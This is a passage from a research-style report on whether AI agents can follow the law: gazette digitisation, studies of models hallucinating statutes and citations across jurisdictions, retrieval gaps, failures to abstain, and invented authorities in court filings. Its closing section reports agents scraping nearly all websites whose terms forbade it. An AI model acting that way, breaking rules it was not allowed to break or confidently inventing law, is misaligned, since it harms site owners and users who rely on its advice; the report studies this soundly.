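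None of the five jurisdictions had a dedicated system for checking that users followed the terms of use. The National Archives emails licence holders when a court has a judgment taken down, and their permission to use it ends at that point. The Cour de cassation recommends that users update their copies at least every 72 hours, but in 2024 it had no way to notify them of changes.

An agent that fetches each judgment when it needs it will automatically stop using any that have been removed. But it has to visit the website repeatedly, which many publishers want to prevent. A single authorised copy puts less strain on the servers, but someone has to keep it up to date. Neither method solves the problem for training, because a developer cannot easily remove a judgment from a model that has learned from it.

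### One gazette page, from paper to structured text

The technical barriers are easier to overcome, though doing so takes a lot of work. Suppose a page in an African country's gazette from 1998 amends the national rules on street markets, replacing "two metres" with "three metres" in rule 12, which sets the gap between stalls. Gazettes.Africa, a joint project of Laws.Africa and AfricanLII, would process the page roughly as follows.

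Before a gazette can be digitised, someone has to find a paper copy. Badeva-Bright (2020) writes in *African LIIs and Laws.Africa are building the largest free and open access* that the project often found gazettes more easily in the libraries of former colonial powers than in Africa. In January 2020 the website had Kenyan gazettes going back to 1906 but Zambian ones only from 2015, so an agent looking for an earlier Zambian gazette would not have found it there. Since then, Laws.Africa has set up scanning centres in several African cities and one in Berlin. LLMC, a library organisation that digitises legal materials, has joined the effort to fill the gaps.

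The next step is to scan the gazettes. OpenUp, a South African civic technology group, found that an archive-quality scan of a 70-page gazette takes up about 300 megabytes. A rougher scan, good enough for text recognition, takes up a hundredth of that. At that length, 21,000 gazettes would take up 6.3 terabytes as archive-quality scans or 63 gigabytes as rougher ones. The rougher scans are enough for an agent, but libraries that want to preserve the original won't accept them.

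Software then extracts the text and records details about each issue, so that readers can filter gazettes by country and date. Badeva-Bright reports that the project added over 21,000 gazettes in three months with this software and the help of library students. An agent can now find the page by searching for "market", but the page shows only that "three" replaces "two" in rule 12. The agent needs the original rules to understand the change.

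An editor therefore has to consolidate the rules by opening the earlier text, making the change and recording when it took effect. This appears to be the slowest step. In roughly its first year, Laws.Africa processed close to 5,000 pieces of legislation from four countries, far fewer than the number of gazettes the project added in three months. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different kinds of work.

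Laws.Africa stores the result in Akoma Ntoso, an open standard for legal documents based on XML, a format in which tags label each part of a text. One tag identifies rule 12, and others record which notice amended it and when. Laws.Africa's software can then compare the law at different points in time, as its *Our Services* explains. An agent helping a trader fined in 1997 could retrieve the two-metre rule, while one planning a market today would get the current rule. Each text also links to the gazette, so a reader can check the change against the original page.

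Governments keep amending their laws, so a collection of laws needs continual updating. Laws.Africa adds new laws and amendments within ten business days in most of the countries it covers. An agent that relies on its collection can therefore be two weeks behind, and should check recent gazettes when a rule may have just changed.

### What AI models can and cannot add

Current models can do much of this work. They can read a faded typescript, recognise that a notice amends a particular rule, and draft the consolidated text for an editor to check. This should make it affordable to process many by-laws that no publisher could pay people to consolidate by hand.

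Language models also make errors that are harder to spot. Older text recognition might turn a smudged "three" into "thrce", which a reader would notice. A model is more likely to produce a real word that fits the sentence, such as "two". A sensible precaution is to have two systems read the page separately and have a person check any number or date on which they differ.

If nobody has scanned a page, a model may be able to tell that it is missing, for instance if a gazette's notices skip from 41 to 43, but it cannot work out what notice 42 contained.

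A model also cannot make its own text official. If its consolidation gives three metres and the gazette gives two, a court will normally follow the gazette. Only an authority with the legal power to do so can adopt the consolidated version. Official publishers can still use software to consolidate the law, as Kenya Law, the public body that publishes Kenya's laws, does with software from Laws.Africa. By April 2026, Kenya Law also had 8,255 issues of the *Kenya Gazette* available for full-text search.

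### Why the law need not become code

Some governments go further and write rules as executable code, an approach called "rules as code". France's OpenFisca project, for example, calculates what a household owes in tax or can claim in benefits. The approach works well for rules that are mostly arithmetic, and an agent can use such a calculator to check its own answer.

Law-following AI does not depend on projects that write law as code. Programmers need the current, consolidated text before they can write the code, so a country that has the code already has the text an agent needs. The code is an interpretation of that text and can be wrong. If a program lets a stall trade until 6 p.m. but the by-law sets closing time at 5 p.m., the stallholder must close at 5.

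## Experiments on what models know of the law in different places

An agent that can't access a law's text can still answer from what its model learned in training. Researchers have begun to measure how reliable that knowledge is, and have found it more reliable for some places than for others.

### One hundred problems in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models about the same 100 everyday legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took the problems from posts on a Reddit legal advice forum, in four groups of 25 covering housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They cut each post to a sentence or two of facts and a question, and removed words that showed what place it came from, such as "DMV", an American name for a vehicle licensing office.

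The researchers compared the solutions that each legal system offers to the same practical problem, a method comparative lawyers call functionalism. Comparing countries statute by statute would be unfair, because their statutes differ in size and subject. For each problem and city, a model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision behind its answer and summarise that provision. Two lawyers looked up the provision online and graded the summary. They called an error a minor hallucination if the summary was right in most essential respects, and a major one otherwise.

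| City | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Each city had 300 answers, so if place made no difference, each would have had about 161 of the 483 hallucinations. The actual counts were 136, 164 and 183. A chi-square test, which measures how far counts are from the expected ones, gives 14.99, and chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand tries. For major hallucinations, the value is 32.07. The test assumes the 900 answers were independent, but they weren't, because each problem came up nine times. For individual models, the difference between cities in overall hallucination rates was significant at the 5 percent level only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the difference in major hallucination rates was significant for all three.

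Both lawyers graded 201 of the same answers, and their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Values above 0.6 are conventionally called "substantial". Each lawyer graded an equal share of every city's answers, so a strict grader would have raised all three rates, not just Sydney's.

The models made up a whole law in only 0.5 percent of answers. When they erred, they usually cited a nonexistent provision of a real law or described a real provision wrongly. For example, one correctly answered that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited subsection (g)(1) when the deadline is in (h)(1). The deadline was in (g)(1) until an amendment renumbered the section, so the model was probably reproducing an older text.

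The hallucination rates leave out an important kind of error for a law-following agent, which will go ahead with a task if it wrongly concludes that no law applies. The researchers did not count it as a hallucination when a model answered that no written law applied. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this answer 75 times in 300, and the other two models gave it 11 times between them. Excluding those answers raises Gemini's hallucination rate from 53 to 71 percent, the highest of the three models, while the cities stay in the same order at 50, 61 and 68 percent.

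The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are from late 2024 and long out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones, so it isn't known whether the gap between cities has narrowed.

### Asking the same question ten times

Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and graded the most common answer. The answers varied even though they had set the models to pick the most likely words each time.

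The more often a model repeated its most common answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to be wrong. The rank correlation was −0.89 for any hallucination and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every increase in repetition. These correlations are so strong partly because they compare average error rates at each level of repetition, so they don't show that a particular consistent answer is right. The correlation for GPT-4o alone was weaker, at −0.60.

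A likely explanation is that a model gives one continuation a high probability when it saw the rule many times in training, but gives several about equal probability when its memory of the rule is vague. An agent could easily check for this by asking its model the same question repeatedly. If it asks ten times how wide a gap the town's stalls must leave and gets two metres, three metres and one and a half, it should stop relying on memory. It would do better to compare the content of the answers than their exact words, because "within 21 days" and "no later than 21 days" are the same rule.

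Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't catch an error that it makes every time. A larger study of Colombian law found that asking other models may not catch it either.

### Colombia

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. The test had 305 multiple-choice questions, 682 short-answer questions and 55 legal problems that needed a full analysis.

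On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5 percent right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 86.9 percent and GPT-5.4 got 85.9 percent. The weakest model got 57.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The companies have since released stronger models.

When the models had to write their own answers, none averaged above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. The score mostly measures how far the facts in an answer match those in an expert's reference answer, so it is not the share of answers that were right. A sound answer loses marks if it leaves out some of the expert's points, and longer answers tend to score higher. A legal expert and two students also graded a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. They judged 41.8 percent of those answers useful to a practising lawyer, an average across strong and weak models.

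Wrong answers were about as relevant to the question as right ones. Manrique and colleagues scored relevance, or how directly an answer addressed the question, separately from correctness, and every model averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 for relevance. Across all 11,055 written answers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.08. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest relevance score but got only 0.340 for correctness. A user who doesn't know the law therefore can't spot a wrong answer by judging its relevance, and neither can software.

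The models' citations were often wrong too. Of 5,140 citations that an AI judge checked, 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent were to a real rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent were to a rule that did not exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3 percent right, while the weakest model got 23.1 percent right. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, though a comparison with human grades showed that it graded its own answers more harshly than those of most other models. Even at GPT-5.4's rate, an agent that relied on ten citations from memory would get about one wrong on average.

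Among the short-answer questions, the models did worst at naming the judge who decided a case (0.24) and at confirming whether a given rule exists (0.28). The second failure is more serious for a law-following agent, which first needs to know whether a rule exists but can often do without the judge's name. Several of the hardest questions concerned recent rulings or a 2022 statute on conciliation, which may have been rare in the models' training data. By subject, written scores were lowest in administrative law (0.31), which covers much of what public authorities do.

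On multiple-choice questions, models that got the same question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3 percent right, less than the best model alone, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. So if two models agree about a by-law, they may share a misconception.

*LegalCiteBench* (2026) found that models are better at checking a citation than at recalling one. Extra training on legal text improved a model's checking but did not solve the problem of recall.

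### Taiwan and Japan

*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official examinations of 2020 to 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 81.0 percent, ahead of GPT-5 with 76.7 percent. In a separate essay test graded by AI, five models scored high enough to pass the exam for lawyers, but none high enough to pass the one for judges and prosecutors.

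The same models were very poor at exact citation. Given the facts of 535 criminal cases, they had to name the provisions that the court applied, and the scoring was strict, tracking provisions down to the paragraph and item. The best model, a small one trained on Taiwanese text, was right 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model had come second to last on multiple choice, and Chen and colleagues attributed its success on citation to memorisation.

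All 13 models got the same 290 multiple-choice questions wrong. The questions covered 149 statutes. Most of these are obscure, such as the law that sets up the National Palace Museum, and a town's by-laws on market stalls are at least as obscure.

Models remembered Japanese case law much less well than Japanese statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that models hallucinated 66.9 percent of the precedents they mentioned in their essays but only 14.8 percent of the laws. They cited the fewest laws and precedents in the essays on criminal procedure, and got the largest share of them wrong there (41.4 percent).

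Scores from different countries can't be ranked against each other. Gemini's 90.5 percent in Colombia and Claude's 81.0 percent in Taiwan were scored on different questions, and the models were released at different times.

### Which country's rules a chatbot assumes

The prompts in the city and Colombian tests named the place. Users often don't, and the model then has to ask where they are, answer in general terms or assume a country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, studied what models do in that case, using 60 short phrases such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage" in English and Mandarin Chinese.

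The experiment covered four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (two versions of Qwen, and DeepSeek). Each model answered with no added instructions, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose rules it assumed. A second person relabelled 150 of them, and the agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.78.

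| Instruction | Models | English prompt, US rules assumed | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | 29.2% | 42.9% |
| None | Chinese | 16.1% | 61.7% |
| Give only one answer | American | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Give only one answer | Chinese | 81.1% | 46.1% |

When told to give one answer, the seven models applied US rules in 74.5 percent of answers in English and Chinese rules in 53.3 percent of answers in Chinese. Without that instruction, most answers in English compared several countries or gave only general principles. The language of the prompt shifted every model's answers in the same direction, whichever country its developer was in.

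The phrases are not typical of what users write, and the study can't show whether the pattern comes from training data, translation or hidden instructions from the companies. But the single-answer condition is probably the closest to an agent's situation, because an agent that books a market square has to act under one set of rules. English is an official language in Ghana, Kenya and India, so a trader in Accra who writes in English without naming the country may get American rules, unless the agent asks or has location data. The audit compares only countries, so it doesn't show whether a model that picks the right country would also pick the right town.

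### Whether scarce text causes the errors

Curran and colleagues suggest that models make more mistakes about places whose laws appear less often in their training data. Far more websites probably discuss the law of California than that of New South Wales, Sydney's state, because California has about 39 million people and New South Wales has about 8 million.

Their best evidence comes from within Sydney. Australian employment law is mostly federal, while tenancy law belongs to the states. Hallucinations appeared in 39 percent of the answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act. Sydney's overall hallucination rate for employment problems was 41 percent, slightly better than the 43 percent in Los Angeles, but its rate for housing was 79 percent, compared with 55 percent in Los Angeles. Housing was the hardest subject on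 average, which explains part of the contrast within Sydney but not why the models did so much worse on housing there than in Los Angeles.

Studies outside law, reviewed in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025), linked the accuracy of models' answers to how common a subject was in their training data, and one of them retrained models to test the link. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' recall of academic references improves with model size and with how common the topic is. Within law, the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which do well on bar exam questions often hallucinate about local statutes, lower courts' procedural rules and rarely cited cases.

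The London results are a problem for the theory that models make fewer errors about law that is discussed more online. English law applies to about 60 million people, more than Californian law does, but the models made more errors about it. Californian law may still get more attention online, but Curran and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data. Models have also made many errors about heavily discussed law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models hallucinated on 58 to 88 percent of questions about US federal court cases, though models have improved a lot since.

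Publishing a law also doesn't guarantee that a model will memorize it. China's national statutes are public, but *CLaw* (2025) found that, for many of these statutes, even the best model's accuracy was mostly below 50 percent when it had to identify a unit smaller than an article. How often a text is repeated in the training data seems to matter more than whether it is online at all, and most law is repeated little. *GuRE* (2025) reports that 64 percent of the passages courts cite from US federal precedents are cited only once, while the most cited 1 percent account for 18 percent of all citations.

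If a model's recall depends on repetition, putting the town's by-laws online would make them much easier for an agent to find but would do little to help it remember them, because few people would ever write about the spacing of the stalls.

### Language, complexity and the choice of questions

The three-city study used only English, so language can't explain the differences it found, though it could matter elsewhere. Chen and colleagues translated the 2024 Taiwanese questions into English and into the simplified characters of mainland China, then tested GPT-4o on each version. The average score stayed about the same, which suggests that language wasn't the main problem. Scores in English were higher for some laws, including one on officials' declarations of assets that borrows heavily from American law, and lower for laws that depend on local numbers, such as tax codes. English may have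 steered the model towards American rules, which would fit Wang and Suresh's results.

The complexity of the law better explains London's result. The models' answers cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. The Los Angeles count was low because California gathers much of its law into large codes. Family problems there mostly led to the Family Code, whereas in London they could lead to the Children Act 1989, the Child Support Act 1991 or the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973. But neither explanation alone gives the order that Curran and colleagues found, because London should have done worse than Sydney if only the number of laws mattered, and best if only population did.

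The choice of questions could also favour Los Angeles. The Reddit forum's users are mostly American, and a post still describes an American problem after the word "DMV" is removed. Using problems from a British or Australian forum might have narrowed the gap.

The national benchmark *LegalBench.PT* (Canaverde, Pires and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn Portuguese law exams into 4,723 short questions. A lawyer checked 33 of them and found that 4 had the wrong official answer. If that rate held throughout, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 88 percent. *LegalBench.PT* also removed questions about particular article numbers because laws change, while Colombia's benchmark kept such questions, which were among the hardest. A good score may not show knowledge of the law. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could answer legal multiple-choice exams from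 the options alone.

### How to separate the explanations

American states offer a good natural experiment because they mostly share a language and a legal tradition, but far more people write about California's law than about Wyoming's. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) has assembled labour law questions that apply to every state, along with the statutory codes of all 50. A researcher could ask a model the same questions about each state and compare its error rates with the number of web pages that discuss that state's rules. *CrossLex* (2026) uses a similar design across countries, where the same facts lead to different legal conclusions.

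The questions would have to be ones on which the states differ. Otherwise a model could get Wyoming right by remembering California.

| Explanation | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce text | How often the training data mention the rule | Language, question and complexity of the rule |
| Language | The language of the question | The legal system and the question |
| Complexity | How many provisions the answer depends on | Language and amount of text |
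| Question selection | The country the problems come from | The places and models tested |

Switzerland is useful for testing how language affects what models know of the law, because it has one national legal system and several official languages. A researcher would need to check how much has been written about each law in each language, since German speakers outnumber French and Italian speakers.

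All these comparisons could miss some other difference between places. An experiment could avoid that by randomly choosing which laws to add more text about to a model's training data. Suppose a researcher takes 200 by-laws from small towns, none of them in a model's training data, and finds that the model gets 90 percent of questions about them wrong. The researcher trains the model on articles about 100 of the by-laws, chosen at random, and tests it again with new questions. If errors fall to 40 percent for those 100 and stay at 90 percent for the others, a lack of text was causing many of the errors. If both groups stay near 90 percent, something else is causing them. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on law.

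### The places without a test

Nobody appears to have published a test of a model's knowledge of the law in any of the 25 places where Nishikawa-Pacher and Hamann found no free official database. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Portugal passed all five of the researchers' checks. China and Colombia did not pass all five but had databases.

Very few experiments have tested models on African law. Thaldar (2025) tested five models on South African private law, but used only three scenarios, and South Africa's statutes received the maximum score in the survey.

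This gap comes partly from the method. The lawyers in the three-city study graded answers by looking up each provision online, which they could hardly have done for a country whose laws aren't online. Benchmarks are easier to write for countries whose law is easy to find, so the published error rates probably understate the problem in the places where law-following AI would have the most difficulty.

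Researchers could still run such a test by choosing places from the top, middle and bottom of the survey's country scores, which are public in a repository called *legal databases*. Local lawyers could then write questions and answers from paper gazettes. The scoring should count "I don't know" as the right answer when a by-law exists only in a binder.

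## Tests of models that are given the law or search for it

Models make many mistakes when they answer legal questions from memory, so researchers have tried putting the right provisions in the prompt and giving the model a search tool. Most of their tests measure whether the model states the law correctly. A law-following agent also has to detect when the law it needs is missing, and to act lawfully while it works on a task. A model may quote a by-law perfectly but break it two steps later, or correctly apply every provision it receives but make up one it did not receive.

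### From query to answer

Suppose the market organiser's agent needs to find out how wide a gap the stalls must leave for a fire engine. It writes a query, such as "market stalls fire access width", and a search program compares the query with every passage in a collection. Older programs count shared words, while newer ones convert the query and each passage into numbers that represent their meaning and look for the passages closest to the query. The program selects the best matches, perhaps ten, and the model reads them and writes its answer.

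An incomplete collection can cause trouble at every step. If the agent has seen only the national statute, its query will use the statute's words and may miss the term the town uses. The search program returns the closest passages it has, even if none answers the question. If the town's by-laws are missing, the best matches will be other towns' by-laws, and the model may read one of those as the answer or fill the gap from memory. The user then gets a figure stated confidently, with a citation to a real document.

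*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for tax documents that refuses to answer if the top passage scores below a similarity threshold. This helps when a question falls outside the collection's subjects. It would help little in the market example, because the next town's by-law on stalls would match the query almost perfectly.

Search can also fail when the relevant document is in the collection. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested search on South Korea's fire-safety rules, using 876 questions that people had sent to the national fire agency. The rules run from an act through an enforcement decree and an enforcement rule to technical standards. A question tends to share words with the act, but the number that answers it is often in a technical standard. Word matching put 23 percent of the relevant documents in its top ten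 results, and the better of two meaning-based programs put 54 percent there. Following citations between provisions raised the better program's result to only 55 percent, though it helped the weaker one more. An agent should do better than a single search because it can search repeatedly and follow citations.

Chae and colleagues also noticed that commercial search engines often ranked pages of the old fire code first, years after a 2022 reform replaced it, because people had clicked on them so often.

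Commercial legal research tools search large, well-kept collections and still make errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which such tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, although some were marketed as free of hallucinations. However, the models behind those tools are now old.

### The same facts in China, California and Germany

If a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China, the minor may be able to cancel it in California, and it may need a legal representative's consent in Germany. *CrossLex* has 385 sets of facts like this and 6,149 questions based on them, covering 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law.

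The questions come in three forms. In the simplest, the model must pick the right conclusion for one named place. In the second, it must pick the option with the right conclusions for all three places. In the third, it must match a conclusion from a pool to each place. It must also cite its legal sources each time, and its citation score falls if it omits a source in the answer key or cites one that isn't in the key.

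| Model, without search | One place, correct answers | One place, citation score | All three places matched | Matching task, citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 60.6 | 86.9% | 51.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 67.9 | 62.7% | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 60.0 | 43.7% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 46.1 | 40.5% | 24.4 |

The near-perfect scores in the second column overstate the models' ability. The researchers kept a question only if three other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, independently agreed on the answer and the sources, which removed questions that confuse models. The matching questions went through the same filter, so the low scores on them are puzzling. The format of the matching task may explain part of the drop, since all four models scored at least 98 percent when they only had to choose the right combination. An agent that works in one known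 place faces something closer to the first task, while one that handles a sale between Germany and California needs to keep the two sets of rules apart.

The researchers then added a search program that identified the place and fetched provisions from its law. This helped models choose the right answer in some settings but did little to raise a combined score that required both the right answer and the right sources. The program searched by matching words, which was the weakest method in the Korean test, so better search might have helped more. Extra training on the benchmark's own questions improved citations substantially, but developers can do that only for places where such questions exist.

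### Thai law on the day of the decision

When an insured woman died without a spouse, children or parents, her sister claimed a lump sum from Thailand's Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that reads today's text will wrongly find that the sister was entitled to the money.

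*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) turned 1,670 decisions of three Thai courts into test items. Three AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the rubric Thailand's bar examiners use. In the first experiment, 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received the sections of law the court had applied, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now.

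| What had happened to the law since | Points lost by reading current law | Agreement with the court, text of the day | Agreement with the court, current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 or less | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Amended | 0.25 | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Repealed | 0.79 | 58.4% | 53.9% |

The loss of 0.25 points is an average over two very different groups of cases. The models lost 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the rule that decided the case, and nothing where it had changed only the wording. Stronger models tended to lose more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed law, probably because it makes better use of the text it gets.

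Checking citations would not have caught most of these errors. On the items where the rule had changed, the models' citation score fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, since an amended section usually keeps its number. An agent therefore can't tell whether its copy of a section is current by confirming that the section exists.

An agent planning next month's market has the reverse problem, because it needs current law but may find an old version. The Thai test shows how often this could happen, though it doesn't measure the problem directly. Of the 156,650 decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked, 51 percent cite law that has since been amended or repealed. They also reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that tests whether a model used the right version.

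A second experiment compared 33 models on 500 of the items, this time always with the law of the day. Each model answered from memory, then with a search tool, then with the court's sections in the prompt. Search helped 27 models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 3.79 to 6.39, which was as good as its score with the sections in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score with search, 7.78, but had already scored 7.40 from memory. Six small models did worse with the tool, most of them because they rarely or never used it.

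Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none of them. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, invented 53 percent of the sections it cited. With search, the rate of invented sections was at or near zero for all 13 proprietary models.

So access to the text corrects most errors of recall, at least for models that use it. But the test conditions were close to ideal. The collection held every dated version of every section of every Thai statute, and the software automatically filtered it to the right date. The researchers did not score citations to ministerial notifications, and the test did not include town by-laws. Claude models helped select and prepare the test items, and one was a judge, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

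### Taking the governing document away

Chae and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the case of a law kept only in a binder in the town hall. They wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked provisions. For example, a floor might count as windowless under one provision if its openings are less than a thirtieth of the floor area, while another law defines floor area. The models answered each question once with both provisions and once with only the first, when the right answer was that the question could not be answered.

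The five models got between 79 and 86 percent right when given both provisions. When one was missing, GPT-4o recognised the gap 72 percent of the time and the other four between 43 and 54 percent. They missed it this often even though the prompt listed "cannot be determined" as an option and told them to choose it if the evidence was insufficient, a hint that a user asking an agent to book a market square doesn't give. All five models are old or small, so stronger ones may do better.

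Two of the models then had extra training on legal text. They got better at answering from memory and from complete evidence, but worse at recognising that a provision was missing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports a similar result from a 2025 study outside law, in which training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at abstaining.

More recent models have the same weakness. Demir gave ten of them passages from American judgments that cite an earlier case, and asked them to choose between five descriptions of what the earlier case had decided and a sixth option, "none of these". The right answer was "none of these" in 1,670 of the 5,314 items. On those items, the six language models that write text chose a wrong description from 38 percent of the time (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86 percent (GPT-4o mini). Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81 percent of the time. These are cheap models,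 and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the flagship models may make this mistake less often.

Abstaining can also be a mistake. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, chose a wrong description in only 30 percent of the items that had no right one. But it also abstained on 26 percent of the items that did have a right one, compared with 4 percent for Gemini.

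Demir's best remedy was to accept Gemini's answer only if a second model agreed. That cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, while the share of items that went to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. If a wrong citation is *k* times as costly as an unnecessary review, the second model is worth having when

18.4*k* + 3.0 > 9.4*k* + 12.7,

which is true whenever *k* is above about 1.1. For a lawyer who might face a fine, or an agent about to commit an offence, it is far above that.

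Developers can also train models directly to abstain. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They took 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and removed the passage that answered each one, along with every other passage on the same topic in case it gave the answer away. The reward models learned to prefer "the context is insufficient" to a made-up answer. The training also improved their scores on questions about American housing statutes by up to 16 percentage points, so the skill may carry over to places with no training questions of their own.

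Letting models say they are unsure can make their errors vaguer without removing them. In a test on Taiwanese statutes, *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) found that three models almost stopped naming exact articles when given that option. But 86 percent of their remaining answers appealed to the law in phrases like "under the relevant provisions", which are harder to check than a false article number.

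None of these tests checks what an agent does when it searches for a local rule and can't find it. Researchers could build such a test from 100 towns whose by-laws are online. They would ask the agent to arrange a market in each town, but hide the by-laws of 50 towns from its search results and leave those of neighbouring towns in place. The agent would pass if it followed each town's own by-laws where it could find them and reported where it could not. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has a suitable format. It uses pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. It gives no credit to an agent that voices doubts but goes ahead anyway, so booking a town square with a warning attached would count as a failure.

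### Invented authorities in court filings

Court cases provide evidence from actual use. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris business school, keeps a public database of legal decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other invented content (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Two other counts cover the United Kingdom or part of it.

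| Who counted | Place and period | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Worldwide, all years to 19 October 2026 | 2,203 |
| Charlotin | Worldwide, 2026 to 19 October | 1,264 |
| Matthew Lee, a barrister | UK, all years to October 2026, confirmed or suspected | 100 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | England and Wales, 2026 to November | At least 25 |

The figures from Charlotin's database are in Demir, the UK total is in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, and the last count comes from Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*. More than half of the worldwide cases date from 2026, but more people are using models and judges now know what to look for, so the increase doesn't show that models have become less reliable. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so the counts can't give an error rate.

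In one of the English cases, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge. Most English High Court judgments are online, so the other side and the judge had a good chance of discovering that the ruling didn't exist. Where courts publish few judgments, failing to find a case is almost no evidence that it was made up.

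Suppose lawyers in one country cite 100 real decisions, drawn at random from all its courts' decisions, and 100 that AI invented. If the courts publish 95 percent of their decisions, a search will miss five of the real ones and all the invented ones, so 100 of the 105 missing citations are false. If the courts publish 2 percent, the search will miss 98 real decisions and 100 invented ones, so a missing citation is about as likely to be real as false. In practice lawyers mostly cite published decisions, so a missing citation is more likely to be false than the second case suggests. But where courts publish so little, a judge still can't treat a failed search as proof that a citation is false, and an invented citation to an obscure lower-court ruling may never be discovered.

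A second reason the databases miss these cases is that they depend on published judgments. The Bureau found its 25 cases by searching published judgments, and Charlotin can list only decisions that he or his contributors can see. In Germany, where the regional courts publish about one civil judgment in 77, a judge could catch an invented citation and say so in a judgment that nobody outside the case reads. A low count may therefore mean either that a country's lawyers are careful or that its courts publish few judgments.

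In 933 of the cases in Charlotin's database, somebody cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that nobody can detect without the text of the judgment. A court filing at least has an opponent and a judge to check it, but if an agent tells a stallholder that no licence is needed, the advice may go unchecked until an inspector arrives.

### Whether agents act lawfully

An agent can know a rule and still break it. Kolt and colleagues therefore want researchers to test both how well agents reason about law and what they do, including whether they ask if an action is legal before taking it. Such tests are recent. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless-looking requests in six areas of EU law and checks whether their actions are illegal, though it covers only single steps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) follows groups of agents through tasks in which complying with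 regulations gets in the way of finishing the job.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) provides the clearest results. Agents built on six models were told to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites, of which 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in the file that lists which pages automated visitors may open. Given only that instruction, five of the six agents scraped nearly all the prohibited sites. The sixth, built on Grok, refrained from scraping 11 percent of them.

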